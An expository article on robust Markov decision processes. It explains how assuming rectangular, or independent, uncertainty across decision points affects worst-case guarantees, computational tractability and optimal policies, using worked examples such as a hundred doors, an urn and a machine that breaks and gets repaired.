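# Independence assumptions across decision points in worst-case safety guarantees

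## What does it mean to treat uncertainty as independent at each decision point?

A worst-case guarantee is a promise that a plan will achieve at least a stated level of performance in every environment in a given set. Planners use such guarantees when they do not know how likely each environment is, or do not trust the probabilities they have estimated. Proving the guarantee requires calculating how badly the plan could do anywhere in the set, which can be very hard when the plan has many steps. Most methods simplify the calculation by finding the environment's worst behaviour at each decision point separately, as if the planner's uncertainty at one point were unrelated to its uncertainty at the next.

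Uncertainty at different decision points is often linked, because a single hidden fact, such as the quality of a batch of locks or the mix of balls in an urn, can affect what happens at many of them. A worst case chosen separately at each point may then describe an environment that could not exist. Depending on the problem, assuming independence can leave the guarantee unchanged or cut it by more than half.

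### Planning when the environment is unknown

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) trace it to the operations research of the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical problem was how to manage an inventory over time. An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step, the agent (whoever or whatever follows the plan) observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and the agent collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The table $P$, which gives a distribution over next states for every state and action, is called the kernel. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

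A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve tossing coins. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use everything the agent has seen and done so far. For a policy $\pi$ and a kernel $P$, the usual measure of success is the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\right],$$

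where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent collects at step $t$, counting from 0, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that $\pi$ and $P$ leave to chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps the planner can drop the discounting. If the only reward is then a 1 for success, the return is simply the probability of success.

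All this presupposes that the planner knows the kernel. In practice planners estimate it from limited data, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warned that the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in the estimate. The robust approach starts instead from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every kernel that the planner considers possible. It might, for example, contain all kernels whose entries lie within some margin of the observed frequencies. The planner then solves the max-min problem

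$$\sup_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The supremum and infimum are the maximum and minimum, extended to cases where a quantity only approaches its extreme. The inner part finds a given policy's worst-case value, which is its lowest expected return over the uncertainty set. The outer part picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Researchers usually picture this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary who has seen the policy chooses the kernel that is worst for it. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) describe the decision maker as risk neutral but ambiguity averse, meaning that the agent averages over the random transitions a kernel produces and assumes the worst only about which kernel it is.

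The worst-case guarantee depends on whether the uncertainty set contains the true kernel. An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes quantifies this for sets that a planner builds from data. If the procedure yields a set that contains the true kernel with probability 95%, for example, then the resulting policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with probability at least 95%.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

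An uncertainty set specifies the range of each unknown probability and which values can occur together. Independence is an assumption about which combinations are possible.

Take one state $s$ and one action $a$, and let $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ be the collection of all next-state distributions that kernels in $\mathcal{P}$ assign to that pair. The set is sa-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

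The product sign means that choosing any one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ gives a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$. An adversary can therefore pick the worst distribution for each state and action independently. The name "rectangular" comes from plane geometry. In a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the choice of $x$ doesn't restrict $y$, as it would on a diagonal line, where $x$ determines $y$.

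A weaker condition groups the actions of each state together. Let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be the collection of everything that kernels in $\mathcal{P}$ can prescribe at state $s$, for all actions jointly. The set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}.$$

In an s-rectangular set, choices at different states are independent, but within one state the choice for one action can limit the choice for another. Ho and colleagues study sets that limit, at each state, the total deviation of all the actions' distributions from their estimates. If an adversary uses the full amount on one action, the distributions for the others must equal their estimates. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

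A small example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much the difference can matter. From a starting state, two actions lead either to a good state, with reward 1, or to a bad state, with reward 0. The agent then returns to the start. One action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. This uncertainty set is s-rectangular because only one state has uncertain transitions. An agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, so its guaranteed return is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. If the planner treats the two actions as separately uncertain, the adversary can send both to the bad state, and the guarantee drops to zero.

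A set is coupled, or non-rectangular, if the choice at one state restricts the choice at another. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, illustrates this on a diagram of an MDP with a variable written on each uncertain transition. The set can still be s-rectangular if the same variable appears under two actions of one state, but it is coupled if the variable appears on transitions out of two different states. Grand-Clément gives a test that needs no diagram. A hybrid of two kernels from the set takes its transitions at some states from one kernel and at the remaining states from the other. An s-rectangular set contains every such hybrid, so a single hybrid outside the set shows that the set is coupled.

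Work on Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities goes back to the 1970s, but the early papers did not single out independence across decision points as a property. Iyengar called it "rectangularity", a term taken from the economists Epstein and Schneider, and described it as "a form of an independence assumption", since the adversary's choice at one moment does not limit its later choices.

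### A hundred doors

Suppose an agent must pass through 100 doors in a row, and the run ends if any door fails to open. Odd-numbered doors fail with probability $p$ and even-numbered doors with probability $0.02-p$. The planner knows only that $p$ is between 0 and 0.02 and has the same value for all the doors.

To model this as an MDP, let each door be a state where the only action is to go on, with a reward of 1 for passing the last door. The worst-case value is then the lowest possible chance of passing all 100 doors. Because each state has only one action, s-rectangularity and sa-rectangularity are equivalent here. The agent also reaches each door only once, so it doesn't matter whether the environment could change during the run.

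Consider an odd door and the even door after it. The chance of passing both is

$$(1-p)(0.98+p)=0.98+p\,(0.02-p).$$

The last term is zero at both ends of the allowed range and positive in between, so the lowest chance for a pair is 0.98. It occurs at $p=0$, where only even doors fail, and at $p=0.02$, where only odd doors fail. Fifty pairs give a worst case of $0.98^{50}$, about 36.4%. The best case, at $p=0.01$, is $0.9801^{50}$, about 36.6%. The planner's ignorance of $p$ hardly matters, because any increase in the odd doors' chance of failing lowers the even doors' chance by the same amount.

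If the adversary can instead choose $p$ afresh at each door, it takes $p=0.02$ at every odd door and $p=0$ at every even door, so that every door fails with probability 0.02. The chance of passing all 100 doors is then $0.98^{100}$, about 13.3%. No single value of $p$ produces this environment, which combines parts of two possible kernels into an impossible one. Two separate choices of $p$ are enough to produce it, one for all the odd doors and one for all the even doors.

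In moving from 36% to 13% the planner has replaced the coupled set with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define one extension for each kind of rectangularity,

$$\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\widehat{\mathcal{P}}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

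Both keep the range of possible behaviour at each point. The s-rectangular extension $\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}$ discards the links between states, and the sa-rectangular extension $\widehat{\mathcal{P}}$ discards the links between actions as well. The three sets nest,

$$\mathcal{P}\subseteq\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{P}},$$

and the original set equals an extension exactly when it already had the corresponding kind of rectangularity. Since a minimum over a larger set can only be lower or the same, the worst-case value over an extension never overstates the worst-case value over the original. The figure of 13% is a true promise about the doors. An agent that faces any of the possible values of $p$ will pass with at least that probability. It is just a much poorer promise than the facts allow.

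The gap disappears if every door, odd or even, fails with the same unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 0.02. The chance of passing all 100 doors is then $(1-p)^{100}$, which is lowest at $p=0.02$, where it equals $0.98^{100}$, or 13.3%. An adversary who may choose $p$ afresh at each door chooses 0.02 every time, so the answer is again 13.3%. The set is still coupled, because one number governs all the doors, but the same value is worst at every door, so the adversary gains nothing by varying it. The extension gives a lower figure only if the set is coupled and the worst value of the shared unknown differs between points.

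"Independent" here means that the adversary's choices do not constrain each other, which is different from statistical independence. In the door example, once the adversary has fixed the probabilities, failures at different doors are statistically independent in both calculations, so both multiply the chances door by door.

### What the extension lets in

The rectangular extension can contradict what the planner knows for certain. Iyengar shows this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and the agent first learns whether it is green and only later learns its colour.

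Write $\alpha$ for the unknown probability that the ball is blue. The chance that it is not green is $1/3+\alpha$. Given that it is not green, the chance that it is red is $\frac{1/3}{1/3+\alpha}$. The product of the two is 1/3 whatever $\alpha$ may be, as it has to be when 30 of 90 balls are red. In the rectangular extension, however, the adversary may use one value $\alpha$ at the first stage and a different value $\alpha'$ at the second, which makes the overall chance of red

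$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1/3+\alpha}{1/3+\alpha'}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ can each take any value between 0 and 2/3, this expression ranges from 1/9 to 1. A planner who wanted a guarantee for a bet on red would compute a worst-case probability of 1/9, even though the probability of red is known to be 1/3. Iyengar describes the independence assumption as equivalent to settling the second stage with an independent copy of the urn.

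Treating the uncertainty as independent can change the chosen policy as well as its worst-case value. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, slightly simplified here, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and makes a single decision. In the first state, the best action yields a reward of 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. In the second, the agent can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability $p$ and lose 1 otherwise. The same unknown $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states.

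A planner who treats the states separately assumes $p=1$ in the first, where the agent then earns nothing. In the second the same planner assumes $p=0$, at which the gamble is a sure loss, and so has the agent decline. The guarantee is zero. But a single $p$ cannot be both 1 and 0, and the gamble pays best exactly when the first state pays worst. An agent that accepts the gamble half the time has an expected return of

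$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)+\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)\right]=\tfrac{1}{4}$$

for every value of $p$. The planner who ignores the link never finds this hedge, because in the extended set it does not work: with $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, the same policy has an expected return of $-\tfrac{1}{4}$.

Such effects cause a common complaint about rectangular sets. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that solutions may be highly conservative if the adversary can choose the worst case for each state independently. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) makes the same criticism of sa-rectangular sets and gives it as the reason researchers have proposed weaker conditions.

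The complaint applies only where a link exists. If each of the hundred doors came from a different maker and had its own unknown failure rate of up to 2%, the set would be rectangular and 13% would be the correct worst case. Despite the problem with the urn, Iyengar considered the assumption often appropriate for problems with a finite number of steps, because the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically unrelated. Planners also adopt it where they know it is false, because it lets them find the worst case one state at a time, using a recursion called the robust Bellman equation.

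## Why do planners make this assumption?

A long plan becomes manageable when the planner can work on one state at a time. Suppose first that the planner knows the kernel, and let $v(s)$ be the highest expected return that the agent can get from state $s$ onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

A planner who knows the value of each possible next state only has to pick the best action in the current one. Dynamic programming applies this step recursively, which saves a lot of computation. With 20 states and 3 actions, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign an action to every state, but one round of the recursion compares only three numbers at each state. Independence across states gives a planner who does not know the transition probabilities the same kind of recursion.

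### The adversary's own planning problem

For a fixed stationary policy $\pi$ and an s-rectangular uncertainty set, finding the worst kernel is itself an MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. It has the same states as the original MDP. The adversary's actions at state $s$ are the local kernels in $\mathcal{P}_s$, each of which gives a next-state distribution for every action the agent might take there. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward.

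A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary picks one local kernel at each state. In an s-rectangular set, every combination of these local kernels is a possible kernel, so finding the worst one is an ordinary planning problem. If the set is also compact (closed and bounded, so that minimums exist), the usual theory of MDPs applies, and some kernel is worst from every starting state. The agent's policies have the same product structure, since its action probabilities at one state do not restrict those at another, and this is why ordinary MDPs are easy to solve.

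To find the best policy, the planner puts a maximum in front of the adversary's minimum. The result is the robust Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_{a}\pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right],$$

where $\pi_s$ ranges over the agent's action probabilities at $s$. If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary can minimise for each action separately, and the agent has no reason to randomise. The equation then reduces to

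$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

The unknown values appear on both sides, so the planner solves the equation by repeated guessing. Write $Tv$ for the values that the right-hand side produces from a guess $v$, and suppose that two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ at every state. A guess enters the right-hand side only as $\gamma$ times an average over next states. For any given action probabilities and local kernel, the two results therefore differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen that gap, so

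$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

A map with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a set of values that $T$ leaves unchanged. Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly and approaches that point from any initial guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

### Three rounds of value iteration

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and let $\gamma=\tfrac12$. While the machine works, the agent can run it hard for a reward of 10 per step or gently for a reward of 9. Running it hard breaks it with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and running it gently breaks it with probability between 0.1 and 0.2. When the machine is broken, the agent earns nothing and attempts a repair, which succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The planner treats these three probabilities as unrelated.

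Value iteration can start from zero for both states. In the first round only immediate rewards count, so the working machine gets a value of 10 and the broken one 0. A working machine is worth more than a broken one, so from the second round on the adversary picks the highest chance of breaking and the lowest chance of repair. In the second round, hard running is worth $10+\tfrac12(0.4\cdot10+0.6\cdot0)=12$, gentle running is worth $9+\tfrac12(0.8\cdot10+0.2\cdot0)=13$, and the broken machine is worth $\tfrac12(0.5\cdot10+0.5\cdot0)=2.5$.

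| Round | Run hard | Run gently | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 13.35 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 3.875 |
| Limit | 14.76 | 15.88 | 15.88 | 5.29 |

The planner can judge how close a guess is without knowing the limit. Grand-Clément shows that the error of a guess is at most the largest change in the next round, divided by $1-\gamma$. The largest change between rounds two and three is 1.45, so the second-round values are within 2.9 of the true values (the actual error is 2.88). His general bound implies that 16 rounds are enough to bring the error in this example below 0.01.

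Planning for the worst case changes the decision as well as the estimated value. Under the most favourable probabilities, running a working machine hard is worth 18 and running it gently is worth about 17, so hard running is the better choice, but the robust planner runs the machine gently.

If an s-rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the fixed point is the best guarantee that any policy can offer. Some stationary policy achieves it from every starting distribution, and keeping a record of the past gains the agent nothing. It also does not matter who moves first:

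$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P),$$

with $\pi$ ranging over stationary policies. The agent loses nothing by committing to its policy before the adversary chooses. This is a surprising equality, because the return over a whole run does not have the shape that standard minimax theorems require. The one-step problem at each state does, and Grand-Clément gives a proof that applies a minimax theorem to each state and uses rectangularity to assemble the results. For sa-rectangular sets he shows that the planner can drop convexity, and that a policy without randomisation is enough.

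### What goes wrong when states are linked

Now suppose the machine uses one of two kinds of spare part. With the first kind, gentle running breaks the machine with probability 0.2, but a repair succeeds with probability 0.8. With the second kind, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. The agent always runs the machine gently.

Value iteration still converges to 15.88 from a working machine and 5.29 from a broken one, because the worst probability at each state is the same as before. But the actual values are 16.2 and 7.2 with the first kind of part, and 16.875 and 5.625 with the second. The true worst case is therefore 16.2 from a working machine and 5.625 from a broken one, and neither kind of part is worst from both states. More generally, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the recursion over a coupled set gives the worst-case value over the rectangular extension, because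 the minimum at each state depends only on the local kernels available there.

With two kernels, the planner can compute both returns and take the lower. It can't check every kernel this way when a coupled set has infinitely many. Computing the worst-case value of even one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which none are known. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of $n$ points and one-way links contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

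The proof turns the network into an MDP. Each point is a state, the agent has only one action, and transitions can only follow links. The agent starts at a point $s_0$ and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to make it return as rarely as possible. An extra condition couples the states by requiring the probabilities of the transitions into each state to add up to 1, as the probabilities out of it do. In the long run, the agent therefore spends equal time at all the points it can reach from $s_0$, so its average time to return is at most $n$ steps.

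For a given average, discounting makes irregular returns more valuable than regular ones. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward that arrives after exactly four steps is worth 0.656 now. A reward that arrives after two steps or six, with equal chances, is worth 0.671 on average. The adversary can therefore never push the agent's return below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and it reaches this figure only if the agent comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time.

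A Hamiltonian cycle gives the adversary a kernel that attains the bound. Conversely, any kernel that satisfies the condition on incoming transitions is a mixture of deterministic routes in which no two points share a destination. If one of those routes returned the agent to $s_0$ early, an early return would have positive probability, and the kernel would not attain the bound. So if the worst-case value equals the bound, the network must contain a Hamiltonian cycle. Anyone who could compute the worst-case value could therefore determine whether the network contains one. Without the condition on incoming transitions, the set of kernels would be rectangular, and the adversary could solve its problem state by state.

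Finding the best policy can be hard even where evaluating one is easy. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies sets of only two kernels, with policies that depend only on the current state and the time. The first proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each stage the agent handles one number and chooses between two actions. Under one kernel, the first action incurs that number as a penalty and the second incurs no penalty. Under the other kernel, the second action incurs the penalty instead. Since the adversary picks the kernel with the higher total penalty, the agent has to split the numbers as evenly as it can. For 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, it can achieve a total penalty of 15 under both kernels, because $8+7=6+5+4$, but finding such a split is NP-hard in general.

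This construction fails against an agent that tosses a coin at each stage, since its expected cost is half the total under either kernel. Li therefore adds a second choice to each stage so that randomising raises the sum of the costs under the two kernels. The problem is then NP-hard for randomised policies too. Step-by-step improvement is not a reliable substitute either. In another of Li's examples, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and every small change makes it worse, but a quite different policy has a worst-case cost of −1. This does not happen with a single known kernel.

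These results qualify a remark by Grand-Clément and colleagues that the main difficulty of robust planning is finding the worst case for a given policy. These researchers have shown that when the recursion evaluates every policy correctly, the best stationary policy is also easy to find. Li's planner can evaluate any policy by comparing two numbers, but it has no such recursion to guide the search for the best one.

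A coupled set may also have no policy that is best from every starting distribution. The earlier example shows this. In that example, one unknown $p$ governs both the reward in the first state and the gamble in the second. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent accepts the gamble.

If the run is equally likely to start in either state, the worst-case return is $\tfrac12\min\{x,1-x\}$. The unique optimum is $x=\tfrac12$, so the agent has to randomise. If the run is certain to start in the second state, the worst-case return is $-x$, and the unique optimum is to decline ($x=0$). The right action in the second state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in the first, even though it is not in the first state and will never reach it. A recursion that gives each state a single value cannot account for that probability.

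With linked states the best policy may need memory as well, because early transitions can reveal which kernel the agent faces.

### Why other sets do not fit the recursion

Perhaps a cleverly chosen coupled set could avoid these problems and keep the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues rule this out for planners who want the equation to work whatever the rewards. Their proof turns on what they call the simultaneous solvability property. Assign a cost to every transition, and write $V_s$ for the costs of transitions out of state $s$ and $\langle P_s,V_s\rangle$ for their total, with each cost weighted by its probability under $P$. The property requires that

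$$\bigcap_{s}\;\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\langle P_s,V_s\rangle\neq\emptyset\qquad\text{for every choice of costs }V.$$

In words, each state poses its own minimisation problem, and some single kernel in the set must solve all of them at once.

In a model with two states and one action in each, $p$ is the probability of staying in the first state and $q$ is the probability of moving to it from the second. If each can be anything from 0 to 1, regardless of the other, the possible pairs $(p,q)$ form a square. When the costs favour a low $p$ and a high $q$, the corner $(0,1)$ satisfies both. If the planner knows that $p=q$, only the diagonal of the square remains, and no point on it has both the lowest $p$ and the highest $q$.

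The case $\gamma=0$, where only the first reward counts, shows why the Bellman equation needs this property. Suppose the agent chooses all actions with equal probability, the rewards equal the costs $V$, and every state is equally likely to be the start. The recursion minimises the expected reward at each state separately, then averages these minimums. The average is the true worst case only if a single kernel achieves all of them.

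Simultaneous solvability in turn forces a convex set to be rectangular. Suppose a convex set has this property, but its s-rectangular extension contains a kernel $Q$ that the set lacks. Because the set is convex, there are costs under which $Q$ has a lower total than every kernel in the set. The total is a sum with one term for each state, and by simultaneous solvability, some kernel in the set minimizes every term at once. $Q$ cannot go below any of these minimums, because its behaviour at each state also occurs in some kernel in the set. Its total therefore cannot be lower, which is a contradiction.

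A non-convex set can have the property without being rectangular. Grand-Clément and colleagues give the example of the four corners of the unit square plus its centre. This set is not rectangular, because it contains $(0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ but not the hybrid $(0,\tfrac12)$. However, the centre makes no difference to the adversary, since some corner always does at least as well.

For this reason the general theorem concerns the convex hull, the set of all mixtures of the original kernels. Grand-Clément extends the result from evaluating a fixed policy to finding the best one. The robust Bellman equation gives the best guarantee over the convex hull, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, if and only if the hull is s-rectangular. The version without randomisation requires an sa-rectangular hull. His notes contain a similar result for policies that are best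 from every starting distribution. If there are at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set guarantees such a policy for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular.

Even when the recursion is not exact for all rewards, it can be exact for a coupled set in a particular problem, and the planner can often check this afterwards. The computed value is the true worst case if the worst local kernels the recursion finds at each state together form a kernel in the original set. The hundred identical doors pass this test, but the alternating doors fail it. The recursion is also exact for some coupled sets, including certain factor models, whenever rewards do not depend on the next state.

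Dynamic programming also limits planners who move away from the strict worst case. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) place a probability distribution over kernels, so a policy's expected return becomes a random quantity. They score the policy with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random quantity into one number, such as its mean or its 5th percentile. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return and meet some standard conditions, they find that only the mean, the lowest possible return and the highest possible return are compatible with dynamic programming.

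A planner who wants both caution and a Bellman equation therefore has reason to optimise for the full worst case. Optimising a percentile is less extreme but NP-hard. Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding information to the state, improving the policy directly with gradient methods, or reapplying a risk measure at each step.

### Convenience and evidence

Researchers used the assumption for decades before anyone proved that the recursion required it. According to Grand-Clément, Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973. They used sets that are now called sa-rectangular, and they noticed the resemblance to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953, in which two opponents jointly influence how a state changes. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, introduced the modern sa-rectangular model and gave practical algorithms for several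 common kinds of uncertainty set. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that the weaker s-rectangular condition was enough, and that without any such condition the best policy may need memory.

Each of these papers gave a sufficient condition for the recursion to work. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe their paper, first released in 2024, as the first to study which conditions are necessary.

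These computational reasons don't show that the uncertainties in a real environment are unrelated. That depends on how the environment works and on what the planner has observed. Planners commonly estimate the next-state distribution for each state and action and allow a margin of error around each estimate. The product of those margins is a rectangular set, which fairly represents what a planner knows if they have separate data for each pair and know of nothing that connects them. The machine's owner also knows that no supplier sells a part that both fails often and is hard to replace. The separate margins include such a part along with the two kinds that are sold, and failure and repair records examined one state at a time would not rule it out. To exclude it, the owner has to build that knowledge into the uncertainty set, and the robust Bellman equation then no longer holds for that set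 under every choice of rewards.

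## Does it matter whether the environment can change during the run?

The hundred doors shared one unknown $p$ that stayed fixed throughout the run, and this link between odd and even doors raised the guarantee from 13% to 36%. If $p$ can instead change from one door to the next, while still having a single value for all doors at any moment, an adversary can set $p=0.02$ whenever the agent is at an odd door and $p=0$ whenever it is at an even one. The guarantee then falls back to 13%. The uncertainty set is still coupled, but the coupling no longer raises the guarantee because the agent tests only one door at a time.

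A planner therefore has to decide whether the environment's behaviour in one state restricts its behaviour in another, and whether its behaviour at one step restricts its behaviour later. In a fixed environment the adversary picks one kernel for the whole run, while in a time-varying environment it may pick a new kernel at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same for the whole flight. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but the wind changes during the flight.

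### What the adversary knows when it moves

In a time-varying environment, the worst case also depends on what the adversary has seen. Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries, all of whom know the history up to the previous step. The first also sees the current state and the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities. The second sees the state but not the action, and the third chooses before seeing either.

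An adversary who has seen the state $s$ and the action $a$ needs to supply only one distribution, and any member of $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ will do. An adversary who has seen only the state has to supply a distribution for each action there, which means a member of $\mathcal{P}_s$. Neither ever has to specify what would have happened in another state, so the links between states have no effect. For a compact set and a stationary policy $\pi$, the worst-case value is

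$$\min_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal{P}}}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{P\in\widetilde{\mathcal{P}}}R(\pi,P).$$

The left expression applies if the adversary sees the action, and the right one applies if it sees only the state. Both are minimums over fixed kernels, even though the adversary can change its choice during the run, because its problem is an MDP, and in an MDP the best choice at a state is the same on every visit.

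If the environment can change at every step in response to the state, the rectangular extension models it exactly and therefore adds no pessimism.

An adversary who moves before seeing the state must choose a complete kernel from $\mathcal{P}$. If the set is s-rectangular, the adversary loses nothing, because one kernel can contain the worst behaviour for every state. If the set is coupled, choosing worse behaviour in one state can force milder behaviour in another. The adversary then has to weigh the states by how likely each one is, given the previous state, action and kernel. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's problem resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a planning problem in which the decision maker cannot fully see the current state.

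The machine from the previous section, which the agent always runs gently, shows the effect. One kind of spare part breaks more often, and the other is harder to replace. Suppose the kind of part can now change at every step.

| When the adversary chooses the part | Worst case from a working machine | Worst case from a broken machine |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for the whole run | 16.2 | 5.625 |
| At every step, before seeing the state | 16.2 | 5.55 |
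| At every step, after seeing the state | 15.88 | 5.29 |

If the machine starts broken, an adversary who moves before seeing the current state first chooses the part that is hard to replace. Once it learns that the machine was working at the previous step, it switches permanently to the part that breaks more often. If the machine starts out working, the adversary chooses the part that breaks more often throughout, so being able to switch does not help it.

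Such an adversary can do far more damage when it can predict the state. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel always sends the agent to the first state, and another always sends it to the second. The uncertainty set contains both kernels and all their mixtures, and the run starts in the first state. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels, starting with the second, makes the agent move at every step, so the return is 0. It doesn't need to see the state, because it knows where it has just sent the agent.

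A fixed kernel cannot do this. If it sends the agent to the first state with probability $\lambda$, the return with a discount factor of 0.9 is

$$\lambda+9\left[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\right],$$

which is never below about 4.99. If the run is equally likely to start in either state, the alternating adversary has to guess the starting state. That costs it half a unit of reward on average, and after the first step it again holds the agent to zero.

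Against an adversary who moves before seeing the state, the agent's best policy may change over time. Grand-Clément gives an example where the adversary is unsure only of the starting state. The agent's best policy guarantees 5/16 by choosing one action with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 afterwards. The best stationary policy chooses that action with probability 3/5 at every step and guarantees 3/10.

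For some coupled sets, fixing the kernel makes no difference. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove this for compact convex sets on which the recursion is exact whenever rewards do not depend on the next state. Under such rewards, each stationary policy has the same worst-case value against a fixed kernel as against an adversary who chooses a kernel at each step before seeing the state, and the best achievable guarantee is also the same.

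These sets include convex factor models, in which every next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown ones. The set in the alternating example is a factor model with a single unknown distribution that applies in both states. Alternation helps the adversary there only because the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depended only on the current state, the adversary would always send the agent to the state with the lower reward, which a fixed kernel can also do.

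### What learning is worth

In a fixed environment, the agent can use what it has seen to work out which kernel it faces. In the earlier example, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, after which the agent returns to the start. Suppose the planner now knows that $p$ is either 0 or 1, so one action always leads to the good state and the other never does, but it doesn't know which.

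The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin on every visit, because leaning towards either action does worse under one of the two values of $p$. With $\gamma=0.9$ it guarantees about 2.37. An agent with memory can do much better. It tosses a coin on the first visit, sees whether it reached the good state, and from then on uses the action that works. This guarantees

$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx 4.29.$$

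An agent that knew $p$ from the start would get 4.74. Without that knowledge, no policy can guarantee more than 4.29, so not knowing $p$ lowers the guaranteed reward by only 0.45, or half the first reward. The limit is 4.29 because the chances of success on the first visit under the two kernels add up to 1, so raising one above one half pushes the other below it.

In a time-varying environment, what the agent learns on one visit doesn't help it on the next. If an adversary resets $p$ on every visit, after seeing the state but before the agent acts, the agent has to guess each time, and the best guarantee is 2.37. If the adversary also sees the action, it can always send the agent to the bad state, and the guarantee is 0. The set in this example is s-rectangular, so links between states don't cause the drop from 4.29 to 2.37.

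The advantage of learning also disappears if the planner makes the set convex by adding every $p$ between 0 and 1. The adversary can then fix $p=\tfrac12$ for the whole run, so both actions succeed half the time and every policy earns 2.37. An agent that knows $p$ is either 0 or 1 can discover which, but when $p=\tfrac12$ the environment in effect tosses a new coin on every visit, and past outcomes don't help the agent choose. A planner who adds the mixtures for mathematical convenience can therefore lose almost half the guarantee, even in an environment that never changes.

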